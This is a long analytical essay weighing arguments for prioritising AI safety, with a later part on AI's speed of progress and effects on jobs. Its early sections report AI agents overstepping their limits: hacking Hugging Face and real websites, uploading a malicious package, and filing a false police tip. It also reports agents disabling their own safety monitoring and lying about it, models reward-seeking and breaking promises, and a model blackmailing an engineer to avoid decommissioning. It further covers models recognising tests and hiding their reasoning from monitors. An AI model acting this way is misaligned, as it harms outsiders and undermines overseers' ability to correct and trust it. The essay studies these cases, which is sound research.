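A large positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference. Most of the habits were trivial, such as using single or double quotation marks in code, so the only reason to choose one was that somebody preferred it. The team had to describe two parties with opposed preferences, because models that read about only one party's preference tended to infer that the others shared it. The team also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a model may treat them as a test. One model picked the users' option, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

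To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. The team then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly favoured the grader as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

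In the most worrying test, which involved honesty, the model had to choose between keeping a promise it had made to a supervisor and completing a task. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early copy the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with 78 for the late copy.

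The late copy had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They could make it more honest, however, and this happened once the model had learned that honesty worked in its favour.

Learning to cheat seems to make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points. A November 2025 Anthropic study had already found wider effects in an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either.

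This is good evidence for part of Carlsmith's third premise, but that premise concerns systems that developers would be willing to deploy, and the o3 copies had received no safety training. The tests were also mostly about coding, and pleasing a grader is quite different from seeking power. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification so that it can pursue something else later. The second is far more dangerous, but the experiment's results are consistent with both.

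### Agents that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing by OpenAI. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the breach as autonomous. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and called it a misalignment incident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that wrote "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" after noting that the attack was outside the intended scope.

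That sentence matters because harm alone is weak evidence of misalignment. Großmann argues that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can cause none, so an observer has to compare a system's behaviour with an intention set beforehand. If people work out the intention after the damage, nearly any bad result will look "unintended". The Hugging Face breach passes this test because the agents themselves described the attack as outside their task.

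Anthropic's incidents are harder to judge. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. A model that attacks a website after being told it is simulated is arguably doing what its operators asked.

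Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. This diagnosis includes a case with no configuration mistake, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

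The behaviour appeared in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or about 21%. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including 9.2 million that it reviewed more closely with Claude, it found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. These results are compatible because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anybody, whereas every AISI run combined a hacking task with an open connection. Neither result is an estimate of how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave, and in all these tests the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in released products.

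Milder cases came from more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one such submission was a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

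In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Two further cases are closer to what Carlsmith feared, a system that works against attempts to fix it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence and admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

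Simulated workplaces provide some evidence that AI agents can have motives beyond their assigned task. In case studies Anthropic published in 2026, agents altered records, hid a code change and coached a human go-between. In some cases, the model acted against the user's instructions for purposes such as protecting another model.

The first half of Carlsmith's fourth premise therefore has some support, since agents take harmful actions that their operators did not intend and acquire access as a means to an end. The damage so far is far below the trillion dollars specified in the second half.

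### Whether training can fix it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure that Anthropic found in 2025. In one fictional scenario, a model reads company emails and learns that an employee is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes used the affair to blackmail him.

The team traced the behaviour to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations and included almost no examples of an agent using tools. In an agent's role, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one scenario, it behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

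They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model declines temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
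| Similar, with reasons and more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because its examples, in which the human has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, look very little like the tests. They still worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

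Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to the update, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These claims can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow learning. After training on dilemmas that resembled the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. They showed, on a limited set of tests, that training can generalise well if developers choose the data carefully. They also warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

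The incidents are a reason to prefer Lindsey's description for now. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail-type tests. Opus 4.7, a later model, still attacked a real company's website. Whatever it had learned about not blackmailing people did not carry over reliably to a hacking exercise, though the comparison is imperfect because the model believed the exercise was simulated.

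Another result suggests why the outcome of training is hard to predict. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. This gives developers another means of control, but they cannot judge the effect of a piece of training without considering the training that preceded it.

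Progress on alignment failures can be fast when they are easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. This approach depends on having a test that shows whether a fix has worked.

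### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic's newest test results look good. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an experiment in a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

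Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The two numbers come from different tests, but combining them shows how much misbehaviour a test could miss. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of scenarios and suspects a test in 96% of them. If suspicion makes no difference, it will misbehave about 3.1% of the time in real use too. But if all of its misbehaviour falls in the 4% of scenarios where it suspects nothing, its rate in those is 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%. The test score is the same in both cases, so it cannot rule out the second. Nobody has shown that the rate is anything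 like 78%, and a model may well behave properly for good reasons even when it suspects a test.

A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse, doing things it would refuse to do to real people. This is one explanation of Anthropic's four hacking incidents. Tests can therefore exaggerate the danger as well as understate it.

Reading what a model writes about its situation is only a partial remedy. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to translate another model's internal activity into plain text and a second to rebuild the activity from that text. If the rebuilt activity is close to the original, the text probably captures real information about it. Using this tool, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being tested but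 did not say so.

Other forms of oversight are weakening too. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Tools that read a model's internal activity may make up for some of the loss. Anthropic already bases production monitors on these tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

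### Two readings of the record

Over-persistence would explain a lot of this. An agent meets an obstacle to its task and works around it, as the Hugging Face agents did when they decided that their task was impossible. The motive is easy to understand and seems to last only as long as the task. Developers can also train against this behaviour, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that they are succeeding. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical human would want.

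Yet Hubinger remained very worried about future models, and someone who fully accepts the over-persistence explanation can share that worry. An agent that treats a boundary as one more obstacle is showing instrumental convergence on a small scale. The damage so far may be small only because the agents are weak, or because people caught them. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers do more reinforcement learning. Großmann adds that even rare failures accumulate at scale. To use invented numbers, an agent that fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks would do so 100 times a day if it handled 10 million tasks a day.

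The record favours Carlsmith over Soares on one point. Soares expected few warnings before a system capable of killing everyone, but there have been many small ones, and people have responded to some of them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time. These small warnings don't show whether larger failures will also arrive gradually.

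The claim that failures are intelligible is fairly well supported, but the claim that they are becoming rarer is weaker, because its best numbers come from the kind of test that models increasingly recognise. The most helpful evidence would be the rate of serious failures in situations that the model takes to be real, measured over several generations as models become more capable. If that rate keeps falling, the reassuring reading is probably right. The worrying reading is probably right if the rate falls only in tests that models recognise, or if agents start gathering access and weakening oversight when no assigned task calls for it.

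Researchers could already run part of this experiment by repeating the promise-breaking test on finished models that have been through full safety training, using invented documents so that nothing in the prompt reveals the test's purpose. If good alignment training works as hoped, those models should keep their promises regardless of which behaviour they have learned the grader rewards, and the 78-point gap should shrink towards zero with each new generation.

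## The argument that obedient AI could change society faster than it can adapt

The second argument for prioritising AI safety is that AI could cause harm by doing its work well. Better training could remove most of the risk of an AI takeover while barely reducing this one.

### Five steps to a rapid transformation

Writing for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi sets out the argument in five steps. The first is that AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields. Cash machines did not put bank tellers out of work, because tellers could move to other tasks. Qureshi imagines a cash machine that also manages the bank's IT systems, contributes to its strategy and advises its customers, all more cheaply than people can. It is not clear why a bank with such a machine would still employ anyone.

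The second step is that replacing so much labour would transform society, as farming and industry did. On one popular account of those changes, ploughs and steam engines supported larger populations and let each person produce more, and the extra people and wealth led to further inventions. Progress was still limited by how fast people could think of new ideas and put them to use, a limit that AI workers would remove.

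These AIs would also be quick to copy, which is why Qureshi expects the change to be fast. A developer whose AI could replace one engineer might be able to run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies. If some copies worked on AI research, they could set off an intelligence explosion.

The fourth step is that such a transformation would raise several severe problems at about the same time. Qureshi lists AI agents with goals of their own, small groups with unprecedented power, easier access to weapons such as engineered pathogens, a new population of digital beings whose welfare might matter, and the conflicts that any of these could provoke. Institutions usually work more slowly. For example, about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement.

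Finally, Qureshi argues that more work on these problems would help and that few people do it. She counts a few thousand, roughly as many as work for one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy.

Any of these steps could be wrong. Qureshi replies that preparing would be worthwhile even if a rapid transformation had only a small chance of happening, "say, 10%". That figure is illustrative, and whether it is high enough depends on how much preparation achieves. In a hypothetical case, money spent on preparing does 50 times as much good as money spent on an existing problem if the transformation happens, and no good otherwise. With a 10% chance of transformation, it does five times as much good on average. If the multiple is only 5, it does half as much. Qureshi accepts that the uncertainty makes it harder to compare AI with a problem like factory farming.

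### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, quantify the speed of the change. Their baseline is total human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much.

Two trends make AI research effort grow. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, it cost $20 to process a million tokens (words or parts of words), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends allow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many AI workers each year, even if the workers get no more capable. This is growth of 2,400% a year, or 600 times the growth rate of human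 research effort.

This makes little difference to the world's total research effort while AI does only a small part of it. Once AI systems collectively do as much research as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades and think it fairly likely within one.

How much growth would it take to fit a century of progress into ten years? A thousand extra researchers do not speed up a field as much as the first thousand did, since the easy discoveries go first. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose technology advances at a steady pace while research effort grows by 4% a year. Each year's worth of progress then takes about 4% more research than the year before, and a whole century takes:

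1 + 1.04 + 1.04² + … + 1.04⁹⁹ ≈ 1,240

A century of progress therefore needs about 1,240 times as much research as the world does in one year now. If research effort doubled every year, a decade's total would be 1,023 times the current annual amount, so fitting a century of progress into a decade would require slightly faster growth. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's fuller model, which also allows for researchers getting in one another's way, total effort has to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year.

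They then compare this with two scenarios for the decade after AI research effort catches up with human effort.

| Growth per year | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

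The conservative scenario assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, which in the model produces more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

To show what this could be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926. The Manhattan Project starts that October, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. Nuclear close calls then happen more than once a year on average. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.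 Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course of action.

The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If people also thought and talked ten times faster, history would simply run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020, the US drug regulator held its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

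### Which problems could wait for aligned AI

Takeover by misaligned AI is only one entry on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of what such a decade would bring.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems behave well until they can seize control |
| Destructive technologies | One deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar |
| Power concentration | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with machines that always obey |
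| Lock-in | A regime stores its values in AI systems whose loyalty never fades |
| Digital minds | If each copy of an AI had a vote, whichever AI copied itself fastest would win elections |
| Space | The first country to exploit resources beyond Earth turns a brief lead into a permanent one |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that take shortcuts on safety overtake those that do not |
| Public reasoning | Anyone can generate endless persuasive arguments for a false claim |
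| Missed benefits | Enormous new wealth reaches only a few people |

They add a category for challenges that nobody has thought of yet, which might be most of them.

Many people who expect superintelligent AI think that only alignment needs attention now. They argue that humanity will lose control if alignment fails, and that aligned superintelligence can deal with everything else if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for superintelligence to help. To decide which, they ask whether a problem will arrive before that help does, and whether the chance to solve it will have passed by then.

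An engineered pandemic could easily arrive before AI can defend against it, because a model can help someone design a pathogen well before any model can run the world's defences.

The best time to agree on how to divide space may be early, while no country knows whether it will be ahead, even though settling other star systems would come late in any intelligence explosion. A country that already has self-copying spacecraft has much less reason to share. Philosophers call this ignorance of one's future position a veil of ignorance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give it as one reason why the chance to solve a problem can pass early. Another is that some remedies, such as reforming a slow institution, take years to work. Early choices can also set precedents, as the first technical standards and laws for the internet did.

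People can also influence how soon aligned AI helps with these problems, and whom it helps. A government might own a system that could give excellent policy advice, but have procurement rules that stop officials from using it. Removing those rules now would let officials use it sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many countries and organisations to keep access to the best models, so that the developers aren't the only ones helped.

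Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a similar list earlier in the Cold Takes post *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He disagreed with the objection that AI may only bring forward the future people would have had anyway, and so calls for no special preparation. But he used it to narrow his list to issues where a choice made during the transition could have a lasting effect on the future.

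Besides misalignment, five issues met Karnofsky's criteria. The first was an imbalance of power between countries. Karnofsky thought AI might produce hundreds of years of technical progress in months, so a country with a lead of a few months could have weapons centuries more advanced than its rivals'. The second was the order in which uses of AI appear. A society that first gets AI for manipulation may handle later developments worse than one that first gets AI for education. The other three were the treatment of new life forms, policies and norms that would survive rapid change, and the speed of AI development itself. Slowing development would give people more time to deal with all the other issues.

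### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Everything above depends on how fast AI improves, and one part of that can now be measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that AI systems improving their own software would cause accelerating progress. The acceleration would last only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the performance of the resulting AI. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled performance and the second improved it only 1.5-fold, the acceleration would die out.

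The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

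Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

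Unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that AI progress made a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reach that view. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

Outsiders cannot check the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, though METR reported finding none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

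*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work, even though it may sound modest next to a century of progress in a decade. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

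Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and experiments, which use computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in progress requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If the acceleration compounds, AI reaches superintelligence within a year in Cotra's simplest extrapolation.

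Anthropic's own judgement has moved in the same direction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

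METR's findings make a software feedback loop more likely than it looked when MacAskill and Moorhouse gave it even odds. They are much weaker evidence for a tenfold acceleration of technology in general, because AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up. Its experiments run on computers, and many of its results are easy to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in several measures since developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

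### Laboratories, trials and factories

Cotra's estimate is also a reason for caution about predictions of explosive progress. If she is right, making researchers about ten times as productive has only doubled the rate of progress, partly because experiments did not speed up as much. Most sciences depend on physical equipment at least as heavily as AI research depends on chips. A drug trial, for example, takes years regardless of how many capable researchers are available.

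The square-root rule gives a sense of how much this could matter. If research in general depends equally on thinking and physical capacity, and physical capacity does not grow, the fivefold annual growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario counts as only 2.2-fold (the square root of 5). In the simplified calculation above, that still yields about 120 years of progress in a decade. If thinking has only a third of the weight, the growth counts as 1.7-fold, and the decade yields about 65 years. Their conclusion narrowly holds in the first case and fails in the second, though 65 years of progress in a decade would still be extraordinary.

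MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this problem by adding a margin, raising the required growth in AI research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two different figures for growth in the conservative case, ten billion-fold in one sentence and ten million-fold in a table. Even the smaller figure is a thousand times the 10,000-fold requirement.

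They also argue that researchers would find ways round many physical limits. AI labour would be so abundant that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most informative experiment. AI systems could reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Firms would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, robots to staff them. General-purpose robots are currently about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person", in the paper's phrase, but better AI would help to control them and better factories would make them cheaper. If robots could eventually build more robots, the supply of human manual labour would no longer limit industry either.

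Another of their replies is less convincing. They say that the overall rate of progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields even if medicine stood still. That may be true, but most of the challenges on their list need more than mathematics. Drone swarms need factories, and space settlement needs rockets. In 2026, for example, AI has settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while most people's lives have gone on much as before. Such uneven progress would bring some of the challenges early and leave others decades away, making it easier to deal with them one at a time.

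### Adoption as the limit on speed

An invention changes society only once people use it. This point is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to reject treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

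Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the technology. They disagree with people who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a belief they find among the heads of AI companies and even some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also disagree with those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

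Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptics are right about the obstacle but should also ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe, for instance by doing more of it in simulation.

They also doubt that AI can yet do research on its own where success is hard to define. In their first tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. The mathematical results of 2026 and METR's assessment do not contradict this, because a computer can check a proof and METR's assessment is about well-specified tasks. They disagree with Cotra about how far skill at such tasks can take AI research before progress depends on choosing good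 questions. That should become clearer soon, since Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve.

Slow adoption would give people more time to adjust to changes in ordinary jobs and services, but it gives much less protection against uses that need nobody's permission. A terrorist could release a pathogen without the regulatory approval that a hospital needs before prescribing a new drug. AI companies can use their own models immediately, and the roughly tenfold speed-up among Anthropic's researchers suggests that at least one company already does. Uneven adoption can itself be dangerous, because if most organisations take 20 years to make full use of AI and a few take one year, those few could gain the kind of lead that worried Karnofsky.

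Kapoor and colleagues expect slow institutions to hold back AI's effects, while MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that institutions will respond to those effects too slowly. Both can be right, and their advice overlaps. Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform and call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Someone can reject the idea of a century's progress in a decade and still think that preparing for disruption deserves far more effort.

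### Whether anyone can steer the change

Ben Garfinkel objects that a huge change is a reason to act only if people can influence it for the better. This objection applies even if all the forecasts of speed are correct. He illustrates it with two historical examples in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Someone in 1750 who foresaw the Industrial Revolution might have tried to help a particular country industrialise first. England industrialised first and became extremely dominant, but 200 years later its position had faded considerably. Farming is a more extreme case, since it is hard to think of anything a person in 10,000 BC could usefully have done about its long-run effects.

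Efforts to shape a technology can also fail because they come too early. An ancient Greek who noticed that some eels give shocks could not have influenced the electrification of the nineteenth century. When Garfinkel gave the interview in 2020, the same worry applied to AI, because the important systems might have been decades away and quite unlike existing ones. The worry is much weaker in December 2026, because the systems now exist, a handful of companies build the strongest ones, and governments can talk to those companies.

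Garfinkel himself describes ways in which AI might be easier to influence than steam power was, one of which involves the risk of war. Nuclear powers deter each other partly because neither can destroy all of the other's weapons in a first strike, and AI might weaken this deterrent by making submarines easier to track. But he is unsure whether people worried about war should therefore work on AI, because hypersonic missiles may be just as destabilising and relations between the United States and China may matter more than any weapon.

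His other example is lock-in. The drafters of the US Constitution made choices that still shape American politics and that other countries copied. If AI brings a similar founding period, a little work at the right time could have effects for centuries. Genetic engineering is a partial precedent, because scientists met in the 1970s to agree on ethical rules for it before it had large effects. Lempel, the interviewer, thinks some of those norms have lasted, although they have become outdated and don't cover some experiments that many people consider dangerous.

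Lasting influence is of little use without knowing which outcome to aim for. Karnofsky had this difficulty with the issues on his own list. He doubted that anyone could say with confidence which digital beings should have rights, or which uses of AI should come first. He was also unsure whether a safety net for mass unemployment would be easier to create now than after the unemployment arrived. He was confident only that AI defeating humanity would be bad and that wise people making the key decisions would be good, though he admitted that it is hard to tell who those people are. This was part of why he prioritised misalignment over the other issues.

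MacAskill and Moorhouse partly avoid the difficulty by favouring measures that would help with many problems. Better forecasting tools, officials who can use AI competently and wide access to frontier models would be valuable whether the first crisis involved drones or digital minds. Such measures are easier to justify than a detailed constitution for outer space, but it is harder to tell whether they are working.

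Garfinkel's objection is about effects that last for generations, and it is much weaker over shorter periods. A government that expects AI to eliminate many office jobs within five years can extend unemployment insurance or pay for retraining without predicting the distant future, and it can find out fairly soon whether either has helped.

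## Jobs, income and public debate: the disruption measured so far

If obedient AI is already disrupting work, the effect should appear in payroll records among the first places, because AI can now do much of what many office workers do and employers can respond within months by hiring fewer people.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could automate the job's tasks, and split them into fifths.

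Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with keeping pace with the rest, the exposed group had a shortfall of about 19% (21 ÷ 110), up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, which is evidence against a general slump in, say, software, because that would normally hurt them too. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

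The overall job market looks much less disrupted. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them held exposed jobs in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs is therefore at most roughly 0.6% of all employment.

It is much harder to tell whether AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree. When the team compared only the most and least exposed fifths, young workers' employment had diverged by 18 percentage points, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps something other than AI has been bad for young graduates. But AI may also hurt graduates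 because it is good at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

Exposed and unexposed jobs were also following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the attribution to AI flawed in response to an earlier version of the study, which reported a 16% decline. The best evidence that AI did play a role is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, with no similar pattern in occupations where they mostly work alongside it.

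Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in junior hiring, since new recruits are harder to train from a distance. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler that covers 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries. Jobs suited to remote work and jobs exposed to AI overlap heavily, and once Lambert and Schindler separated the two, most of the AI effect on junior hiring disappeared. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the ADP data, their 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. Remote work therefore cannot account for most of the gap at these American firms, though it may explain much of the fall in junior hiring elsewhere.

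### France and Canada

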